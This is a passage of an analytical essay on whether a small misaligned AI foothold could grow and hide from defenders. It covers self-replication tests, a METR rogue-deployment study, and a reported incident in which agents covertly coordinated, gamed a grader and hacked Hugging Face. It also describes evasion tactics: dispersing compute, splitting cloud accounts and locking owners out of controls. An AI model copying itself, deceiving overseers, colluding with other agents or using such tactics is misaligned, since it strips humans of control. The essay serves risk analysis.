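Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa comes closest to a resource jump. At a meeting in Cajamarca, Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor's attendants and took Atahualpa prisoner. His subjects kept obeying his orders, so Pizarro could use his authority to collect an enormous ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro could gain so much at once because the empire was highly centralized. A company whose computers all take instructions from one control system has a similar weakness.

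Critics replied that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out, and it killed many of their soldiers and commanders. An epidemic had probably also killed an earlier Inca emperor, whose death led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that disease gave Europeans no such advantage in Asia, where Afonso won anyway, so it may have contributed without being the main cause. That answer relies heavily on Afonso, who is the weakest of the three examples of a takeover because he took trading ports rather than whole empires.

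Cortés's local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The two sides were roughly similar in size, and Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's force. He won by dividing a majority and leading part of it, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo can fairly count this as good strategy. A foothold could try the same by offering one company or government an advantage over its rivals, but it would fail if the majority refused such offers.

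The three conquests are good evidence that a small actor can sometimes beat a much larger one without first outgrowing it, but estimating how often would require counting the failed expeditions too. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards inland through Florida, and four of them survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

### Seizing and holding

Cortés took the Aztec ruler hostage inside Tenochtitlan, but in June 1520 the Aztecs forced him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. He returned within a year because allies sheltered him and ships brought more men, horses and gunpowder from ports the Aztecs couldn't reach. An AI foothold with copies or money in places defenders can't reach could recover from a failed attempt to seize power in the same way.

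Defenders can usually reverse a sudden gain if the foothold needs someone else's cooperation to use what it took, but they have much less power over anything it can copy or use on its own.

| What the foothold seizes | How defenders can respond | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | The provider closes the account | Anything the copies did or sent elsewhere first |
| Stablecoins | The issuer freezes them | Tokens already converted |
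| Bitcoin or ether | Exchanges refuse to accept it | Coins already spent |
| A developer's data center | The owner cuts the power | Models already copied to other machines |
| A copy of a model | Defenders delete the copies they find | Copies they don't find |

A jump that reveals the foothold can leave it worse off, even if it keeps the gains. Suppose a hidden foothold grows at 23% a month and loses 5%, for net growth of 18%. It then seizes ten times what it had, and the defenders, now alert, start to remove 30% a month, so the foothold shrinks by 7% a month. After about nine months it is smaller than it would have been if it had stayed hidden. A patient foothold would therefore avoid a conspicuous theft unless it could do something decisive in those nine months or was already losing.

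A brief seizure is enough if the foothold uses it to gain something permanent. An owner who cuts the power to a hijacked data center after a day gets all the chips back, but a day may be long enough to copy the models or to help someone build a weapon. The AI can also make a seizure permanent by disabling the people or systems that would have reversed it, for example by locking the owner out of the power controls. Controls that the AI can't reach, such as a manual switch at the site, make that much harder.

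## How far have AI systems got in gaining and spreading footholds?

A misaligned system can outlast its first computer only if copies run elsewhere. For each copy, it has to get into another machine, transfer its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. Researchers have tested most of these steps, at first one at a time.

### Copying a model onto another computer

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, splits self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, installing them on new hardware and persisting there. On 15 of its 20 kinds of task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that does well on the separate tasks could still fail to complete the whole sequence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that scores on self-replication tests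 rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence. Each run had an AI agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable website on another. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and install a complete model and the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

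In these tests, the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download, because Anthropic doesn't give them access to their own weights.

| Model | Runs that took full control of the machine | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
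| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models had more trouble with copying than with breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the machine in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. Nearly all the improvement in later Claude models came from better copying. OpenAI's models improved too, from no successes in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4. Developers have released much stronger models since, so current systems would probably do better against similarly easy targets.

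The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124. Leaving out refusals gives the right measure for a misaligned system that is trying to spread, because it wouldn't refuse.

Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. In a single demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. In repeated trials where the agent had to launch the next attack itself, one Qwen model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and another in 1 of 16, or about 6% for each.

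### From copying time to a growth rate

The chain took about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept making new ones at that pace, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes, and one copy would become 20,000 in about 13 hours.

Failed attempts slow growth. If a copy makes one attempt an hour, it has to last about 17 hours to replace itself at a 6% success rate, and about three hours at 33%. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted that long would succeed about 14 times at the lower rate and 79 times at the higher one, so the reproduction number would be far above one.

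But this assumes that the copies never run out of machines like those in the test. If only one in a thousand of the machines they tried was suitable, even the higher success rate would give a reproduction number of 0.08, and the population would die out. To break even, about one machine in 80 would have to be suitable. (A quick scan could rule out many unsuitable machines in much less than an hour, so the real requirement may be lower.)

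Few servers on the internet have graphics processors with enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are also reachable and badly secured is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. They didn't test this, because they told the agent which machine to attack. Each target also had one simple flaw, stored its login details where an intruder could find them, and lacked the firewalls and intrusion alarms that a company would normally use.

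Model size also affects how far a foothold could spread. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model runs on two H100s. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. A foothold made of small models could use more of the world's machines, but each copy would be less capable.

Nobody tried to remove the copies, and the researchers ended the chain after three hops. The tests therefore roughly measure how fast copies can appear on easy targets, but not how fast defenders can remove them.

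### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A misaligned system inside an AI company could try to use the company's own graphics processors instead of searching the internet for some. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether such a system could start a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

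METR organized the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

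The evidence on means came from benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own experience. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, at least where the result was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

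To test what opportunities a misaligned AI would have, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plan almost immediately with it. Current models do much of their planning in written reasoning, which companies can monitor, so the same attack would have been very hard for them.

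The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and they could redact private information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't check much of the evidence.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second edition had appeared by early December. The closest thing to an update is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a narrower review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) that relies only on Anthropic's internal report. They thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably still low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

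### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

OpenAI traces the incident back two months, to May 12, when an agent couldn't find a file it needed and left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied software to the agents. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

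On June 26, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the service. A security alert went off the next day. The staff who investigated it linked the activity to the test and to the improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The first message board went down on July 4 because the agents' growing traffic overloaded the service, not because defenders acted against it. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, found that agents had administrator access, and switched to a clean version on July 6, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize how important the message board was. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

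By the following afternoon, agents were leaving one another messages again. Late that evening, another agent, apparently unaware of the earlier board, started what became the main one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the main board's growth from the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs.

| Time since the main board began | Agents that had taken part | Doubling time since the previous count |
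|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 31 minutes |
| 6 hours | 76 | about 6 hours |
| 5 days | about 1,200 | about 29 hours |

Growth slowed sharply within the first six hours, perhaps because most of the running agents likely to look at the board had already found it. If the 31-minute doubling time had lasted, more than 50,000 agents would have joined within eight and a half hours.

OpenAI supplied the later recruits by launching more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these agents joined. The total of 1,200 therefore doesn't show how fast the group would have grown if OpenAI had launched no more agents. It also includes agents that had already stopped taking part. Most of the agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never joined. METR says there were tens of thousands, although its president put the number at about 10,000 in Senate testimony that Liu (2026) reports in *Senate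 Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents looked for ways to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grader worked. On July 11, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of the 533 then-active agents taking part rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in all.

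Activity fell early on July 12, when many of the agents' runs, including those of all eleven main coordinators, ended at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, a separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20. That was 12 days after the main board began and 23 days after the staff had looked into the first alert. The attack had started, peaked and ended in the meantime. (How such delays combine with growth in general is a separate question.)

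Once OpenAI treated the matter as urgent, it acted quickly. In the first hours of July 20 it removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. This fits METR's conclusion from the spring that agents couldn't withstand a high-priority shutdown. But the investigation in early July had found the break-in without stopping the communication behind it, so an investigation is a strong defense only if the people running it know what to look for.

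Stopping the agents also didn't remove everything they had gained. On July 19, agents running on a different model in a separate test found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. So part of a foothold can survive even when no copy of the original system is running.

### When the majority's own agents change sides

The group of agents on the message board grew by recruitment, not by agents copying themselves. Agents that OpenAI had launched for its own purposes began to work for one another, which contradicts the assumption that the majority's AI systems stay loyal.

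A foothold needs to grow less to catch up with the majority if it recruits agents than if it buys chips. Buying a chip leaves the majority's existing chips alone, but recruiting an agent also takes that agent from the majority. If the total number of agents stays fixed, a foothold with 0.1% of them reaches parity after growing 500-fold, or about nine doublings. It also doesn't have to wait for factories to make new chips, because its recruits are already running on someone's hardware.

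The recruitment in July was partly organized. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. According to METR, many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six examples of agents that briefly considered alerting a human.

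These agents may have been unusually easy to recruit. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR relied heavily on AI to analyze the records, including one of the two models involved in the attack, so its account of the agents' reasoning is less certain than its timeline.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested under more controlled conditions whether agents copy one another's misbehavior. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Every agent could see what six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated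 rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

That gap probably exaggerates the neighbors' influence. The planted cheater's six neighbors made up only about 3% of the agents that Vaid hadn't planted, so most of the 11% must have started cheating without seeing the planted one. The choice of problem also mattered, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Agents given a problem that invites cheating are more likely both to cheat and to have neighbors that do.

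Vaid's smaller experiments isolate the effect better, because they changed only what the agents saw. When the shared record showed one cheat that the system had accepted, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents that saw one still cheated.

The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but barely passed to a new agent. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Agents recruited this way disappear when their runs end, as they did on July 12, so the group needs a steady supply of new ones.

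A reproduction number for recruitment depends on how long recruits stay active and how many other agents are open to joining. Suppose each recruit stays active for two days and would win over one agent a day if every agent were open to joining. If only a fraction *u* of agents are open, each recruit brings in 2*u* others, so the group grows only if more than half of agents are open to joining.

A majority can lower that fraction by using models that don't copy cheats. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

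Copying a forbidden shortcut is very different from joining an effort to take power. Vaid's agents could see that the shortcut would help them pass their own test, and the agents at OpenAI had a similar reason to cooperate. A foothold with a different goal would have to offer something to the agents it recruits or deceive them about what they were helping with.

### Growth outside the laboratory

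The agents gained far fewer machines outside OpenAI than they gained members inside it. They first ran commands on one of Hugging Face's machines on July 11, and by July 13 they had done so on 41. These machines all did the same job, so what worked on one was likely to work on the next. If the number had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have matched the number of AI chips in the world in about nine days, but moving on to another company with different defenses would have been much harder.

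The agents also used outside services that they hadn't broken into. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a separate incident in which OpenAI agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. A website like that can help agents coordinate, but it doesn't give them computing power to run on.

In both incidents, OpenAI was paying for the computers that ran the models. A foothold that had to find its own computers would grow only as fast as it could rent, buy or break into suitable ones, and neither the replication tests nor the July attack measured that speed. The 54-minute copies and the 31-minute doublings are evidence of how quickly a foothold could spread through machines or agents already within its reach. They can't be used as *g* in the parity formula, because *g* is a rate the foothold could sustain for ten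 doublings while defenders were removing part of it.

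## Can an actor grow large and stay hidden?

As a foothold grows, it uses more electricity and chips, moves more money and probably relies on more human helpers. Each of these gives defenders another way to notice it. If size always reveals an actor, the majority can safely miss a small foothold, because it will find out before the foothold becomes dangerous.

### The chance of staying hidden

Let *h* be the monthly rate at which defenders discover footholds of a given kind. If *h* stays constant, the chance that a foothold remains hidden for *t* months is

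exp(−*ht*).

At *h* = 0.05, or about a 5% chance of discovery each month, a foothold has a 55% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 30% chance for two.

If size gives an actor away, *h* rises as the foothold grows. In the simplest version it is proportional to size, so that *h* = *aN* for a foothold of *N* chips. If the foothold grows exponentially at a rate *g* from *N*₀ chips, its chance of reaching *N* chips unnoticed is

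exp(−*a*(*N* − *N*₀)/*g*).

Suppose a foothold starts with 100 chips and doubles every three months. The table compares a constant discovery rate of 5% a month with a rate of 5% a month for every thousand chips. The two rates are equal when the foothold has 1,000 chips.

| Chips reached | Months needed | Still hidden, constant rate | Still hidden, rate proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 61% | 82% |
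| 5,000 | 17 | 43% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 37% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 23 | 32% | 1.3% |
| 40,000 | 26 | 27% | 0.02% |

A foothold that has reached 20,000 chips unnoticed will probably reach 40,000 unnoticed if the detection rate is constant, but almost never will if the rate is proportional to its size. In the proportional case, half the total risk of detection on the way to 20,000 chips comes in the last three months.

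In both cases the result depends on the ratio *h*/*g*. If the foothold doubled every month instead of every three months, its chance of reaching 20,000 chips under the proportional rate would rise from 1.3% to 24%. Concealment usually slows growth, and a method that halves the growth rate is worth using only if it cuts the discovery rate by more than half.

### Electricity and heat

An actor with its own hardware can't avoid using electricity. Parshall calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night, so a site with constant use stands out. Only six of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts had a load that steady.

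Utilities already find smaller loads than this. In 2018, a utility in Washington State found cryptocurrency mines in people's homes by looking for sustained jumps in consumption. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

Small sites can still add up to a very large hidden load. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 megawatts, or three times what 20,000 chips would draw. Parshall estimates some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 chips. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power it sent out with what customers' meters recorded. But this worked because the growers were stealing, and a foothold that paid for its power would create no such discrepancy. Illegal cryptocurrency mining also persists on a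 large scale. Parshall cites a Russian Energy Ministry estimate from May 2026 that it draws 300 megawatts in the North Caucasus alone.

An operator could also put chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes the chips would go unnoticed if the business used at least five times as much power as they did, and asks how many random inspections it would take to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site in the United States within two years. The answers below are for a training run that would occupy about 20,000 chips for those two years, the same number as the foothold has in the earlier examples.

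| Chips per site | Hidden sites needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 12 | 77 |
| 128 | 174 | 181 |
| 16 | 1,313 | 267 |

Smaller clusters of chips can be hidden in more places. About 235,000 American sites could conceal 16 chips, while fewer than a thousand could conceal 2,048. But an operator who uses small clusters needs many more sites, and inspectors only have to find one.

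A smaller foothold is much harder to find through random visits. Inspectors would need about 2,650 visits a year if it had 131 sites with 16 chips each, and about 24,000 if it had 13 sites. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 a year. The chance that a random visit finds something is proportional to the number of hidden sites, so this is the proportional case in the first table.

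Finding one site would leave nearly all of the foothold running. At 267 visits a year, inspectors would check about 0.2% of the possible hosts in two years and find, on average, three of the 1,313 sites. Parshall also assumes that inspectors never overlook hidden chips, that operators use the public grid, and that a treaty already puts all declared data centers under inspection.

Satellites can spot the cooling equipment of a large data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. One image classifier it cites found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. For satellites, *h* is close to zero below some size and jumps above it.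 A foothold with 20,000 chips in one building would be over the limit, but the same chips split evenly across 20 buildings would not. The paper adds that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if owners actively conceal them.

A power meter can also give evidence of what the chips are doing. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging data, so their power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm while the operator tries to disguise it. The best disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute checks, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

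Repeated checks therefore help a great deal, though less than the formula predicts. If the 288 checks in a day were independent, almost no run would go undetected, but up to 13% did. A run that is hard to recognize in one check is probably hard to recognize in the next. Kimpson and colleagues also set a stricter limit on false alarms for the whole day, which makes missed runs more likely. In small-scale tests, disguised training took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. The method wouldn't find a foothold that only runs finished models, because running them doesn't produce the rhythm it detects.

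### Chips, payments and people

Sales records can reveal hardware that satellites would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A foothold of 20,000 chips would be 2% of that remainder. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could fill some of the gaps.

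Chip smuggling gives an idea of how much hardware a front company can collect. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be their final user. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these servers amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the size of the foothold in the example. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors.

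They announced charges in March 2026, more than a year after the purchases began. That same month, the US Department of Justice charged three people over a separate plot that allegedly began in May 2023, almost three years earlier. Detecting the schemes took less time than this, since investigators usually know about a crime well before they charge anyone. The charges in both cases are still allegations.

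Nobody knows what fraction of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Its estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China depends heavily on that assumption. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Selling these chips is legal once they are inside China, which gives smugglers an advantage that a rogue AI would probably lack.

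Missing chips can be easier to detect than to trace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 individual shipments of restricted chips to China and Hong Kong, together worth $13.4 million. It says the true volume is almost certainly higher. The $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures is more than 200 times the value of the shipments C4ADS found.

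Hardware also needs people to maintain it. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one repair visit a year, so a foothold with 1,250 small sites would need about 1,250 a year. Electricians, internet installers and building staff might also notice an unusual installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, such as whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. But people working for a rogue AI can report it only if they realize who their employer is.

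A foothold that rents its chips avoids most of these traces, because the provider supplies the building, power and technicians. The provider still sees a customer and a payment. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $29 million a month, and few new customers spend that much. If a thousand accounts rented 20 chips each, each account would pay about $29,000 a month and could look like an ordinary small company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens splitting work among cloud providers to the way money launderers split deposits to stay below reporting limits. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include identity checks on cloud customers.

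### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

A foothold could also run on computers it has broken into. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. In the cases it investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). For espionage and for North Korean IT workers, it was 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that intruders install on equipment standard security software can't monitor.

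If the discovery rate is constant, a median of 122 days implies a rate of about 17% a month. For a foothold made of many separate intrusions, that would also be the removal rate if defenders closed each intrusion when they found it and it didn't lead them to others. In the earlier example, where the foothold doubled every three months and the majority every year, removing 17% a month was just enough to stop the foothold's share from rising. A foothold as stealthy as a typical spy would therefore roughly hold its share. At a median of 14 days, defenders would find 78% of the intrusions within a month, and the foothold would shrink quickly.

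The true times are probably longer, because Mandiant can't count intruders who are never caught. In 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion, which a foothold trying to stay hidden would not do. But an AI running on stolen chips may be easier to notice than a spy copying documents, because the spy needs very little computing power while the AI takes chips away from their owner's work.

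Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control, can last much longer than a typical intrusion. US prosecutors said in 2024 that the operator of a botnet called 911 S5 began taking over home computers in 2014 and eventually controlled millions. People knew the network existed because he sold access to it, but the police didn't arrest him until May 2024. Security researchers identified the Conficker worm soon after it appeared in 2008 and blocked many of the internet addresses it used to receive instructions. Hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it years later. The owner of a hijacked home computer loses too little to have a strong reason to investigate, but few home computers could run a capable AI model.

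### What dispersal costs

Developers usually train a model in one building because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Newer methods let clusters train separately for a while and then combine their results, but each cluster must hold a complete copy of the model in memory. Startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but leading models are far larger.

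Parshall's figures come from a simulator built for Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which examines whether developers could avoid regulation by spreading their training across many sites. The operator would need the 1,313 sites in the earlier table if each had as much memory as necessary. If each had only the memory that one draft treaty would allow without registration, the operator would need 33,838 sites, because it would have to train a smaller model for much longer to get the same performance. Rahman recommends memory limits on unregistered clusters, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

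Dispersal hinders the foothold much less if it only runs a finished model. If each copy needs eight chips, a 16-chip site could run two copies, and copies at different sites could coordinate by exchanging text, which needs very little bandwidth. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. To contain such a model, governments would have to find and watch even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses to a self-spreading model, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail.

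He recommends that new AI chips have to confirm their location to work, which would help find small clusters as well as large ones. But this would not affect chips already sold. A dispersed foothold could keep running on those for a long time, though it would struggle to train a better model.

### Noticed, recognized, located

Defenders can notice part of a foothold without knowing what it is. A utility that sees a steady load may suspect a cryptocurrency mine, and a cloud provider that finds a stolen credit card will suspect an ordinary thief. Either may shut down what it has found, which shrinks the foothold but gives the majority no reason to look for the rest. Similarly, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff mistook a real security alert for part of a test.

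To contain the whole foothold, defenders have to notice something, recognize it as a misaligned AI and then locate its other parts. Suppose each step takes five months on average, with a constant chance of completion each month. After a year there is a 91% chance that defenders have noticed something, a 69% chance that they have recognized what it is and only a 43% chance that they have located the rest. (How long they then take to act is a separate question.)

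Finding the rest of an intrusion gets harder with time because the evidence disappears. Mandiant warns that many companies keep their security logs for only 90 days. After an intrusion that lasted 393 days, investigators may be unable to tell how the intruder got in or what else it reached.

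## How much of its resources does a majority put into defense?

Searching for a hidden foothold takes people, money and computing power, and the majority uses nearly all of these for something else. If it has 99.9% of the world's resources and puts 1% of them into defense, the defenders have about ten times as much as the foothold, not 999 times. In general, for a mobilized fraction *m* and a foothold with a share *s* of all resources, the defenders have

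*m* × (1 − *s*)/*s*

times as much as the foothold. For a foothold of one thousandth, this gives:

| Mobilized fraction | Defenders' resources, as a multiple of the foothold's | Doublings the foothold must gain to match the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 400 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 999 | 10 |

If the foothold gains three doublings a year on the majority, as in the earlier example, it takes about 13 months to match defenders who use 1% of the majority's resources and about 35 months to match defenders who use 40%. A fortyfold increase in effort delays this by less than two years, although the defenders also have a much better chance of destroying the foothold in that time. The foothold also has to support itself, so if many of its copies are making money, the defenders' real advantage is larger than the table suggests.

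### Military spending in peace and war

Military budgets are the best records of how much societies spend on defense. The world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, or 2.5% of output, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. The United States spent 3.1% of its output, Germany 2.3% and China an estimated 1.7%. If a foothold held one thousandth of the world's resources, defenders using 2.5% would have 25 times as much as the foothold. But countries keep most of these forces to deter one another, so they might hesitate to turn them on a common enemy.

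The share of resources spent on defense can rise a great deal in wartime. Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, gives yearly figures for the main powers in that war. For Ukraine, SIPRI's *World military expenditure reaches new record high as European spending surges* (2023) first estimated 34% for 2022. Tian, Lopes da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2023*, put the share at 37% for 2023, up 11 percentage points from 2022, which implies a revised 2022 figure of about 26%.

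| Country | Share of output at the start | Share after the rise | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% (1939) | 42% (1943) | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | 15% (1939) | 53% (1941) | 2 years |
| Soviet Union (constant prices) | 17% (1940) | 61% (1942) | 2 years |
| Germany | 23% (1939) | 70% (1943) | 4 years |
| Italy | 8% (1939) | 23% (1941) | 2 years |
| Japan | 22% (1939) | 76% (1944) | 5 years |
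| Ukraine | 3.2% (2021) | about 26% (2022) | 1 year |
| Russia | 3.7% (2021) | 7.5% (2025) | 4 years |

Ukraine's military spending grew by 640% in 2022, the largest one-year increase SIPRI had ever recorded. Its share of output rose about eightfold, to 26%. That is three doublings, the same amount the foothold in the example gains on the majority in a year, so defenders who mobilized as fast as Ukraine would end the year with the same ratio to the foothold as they started with. They couldn't do it again the next year, because eight times 26% is more than their entire output. Ukraine's share rose only to 37% in 2023 and 40% by 2025.

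Very high defense shares are hard to sustain. Harrison writes that excessive mobilization nearly collapsed the Soviet economy, and that the German and Japanese economies did collapse in 1945. Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025 and received $52.2 billion from its partners to support its state budget. A majority that includes nearly the whole world would have no outside partners to help it. But the United States held its defense share at 42% in 1943 and 1944, so a rich majority could probably keep up a large effort for some years.

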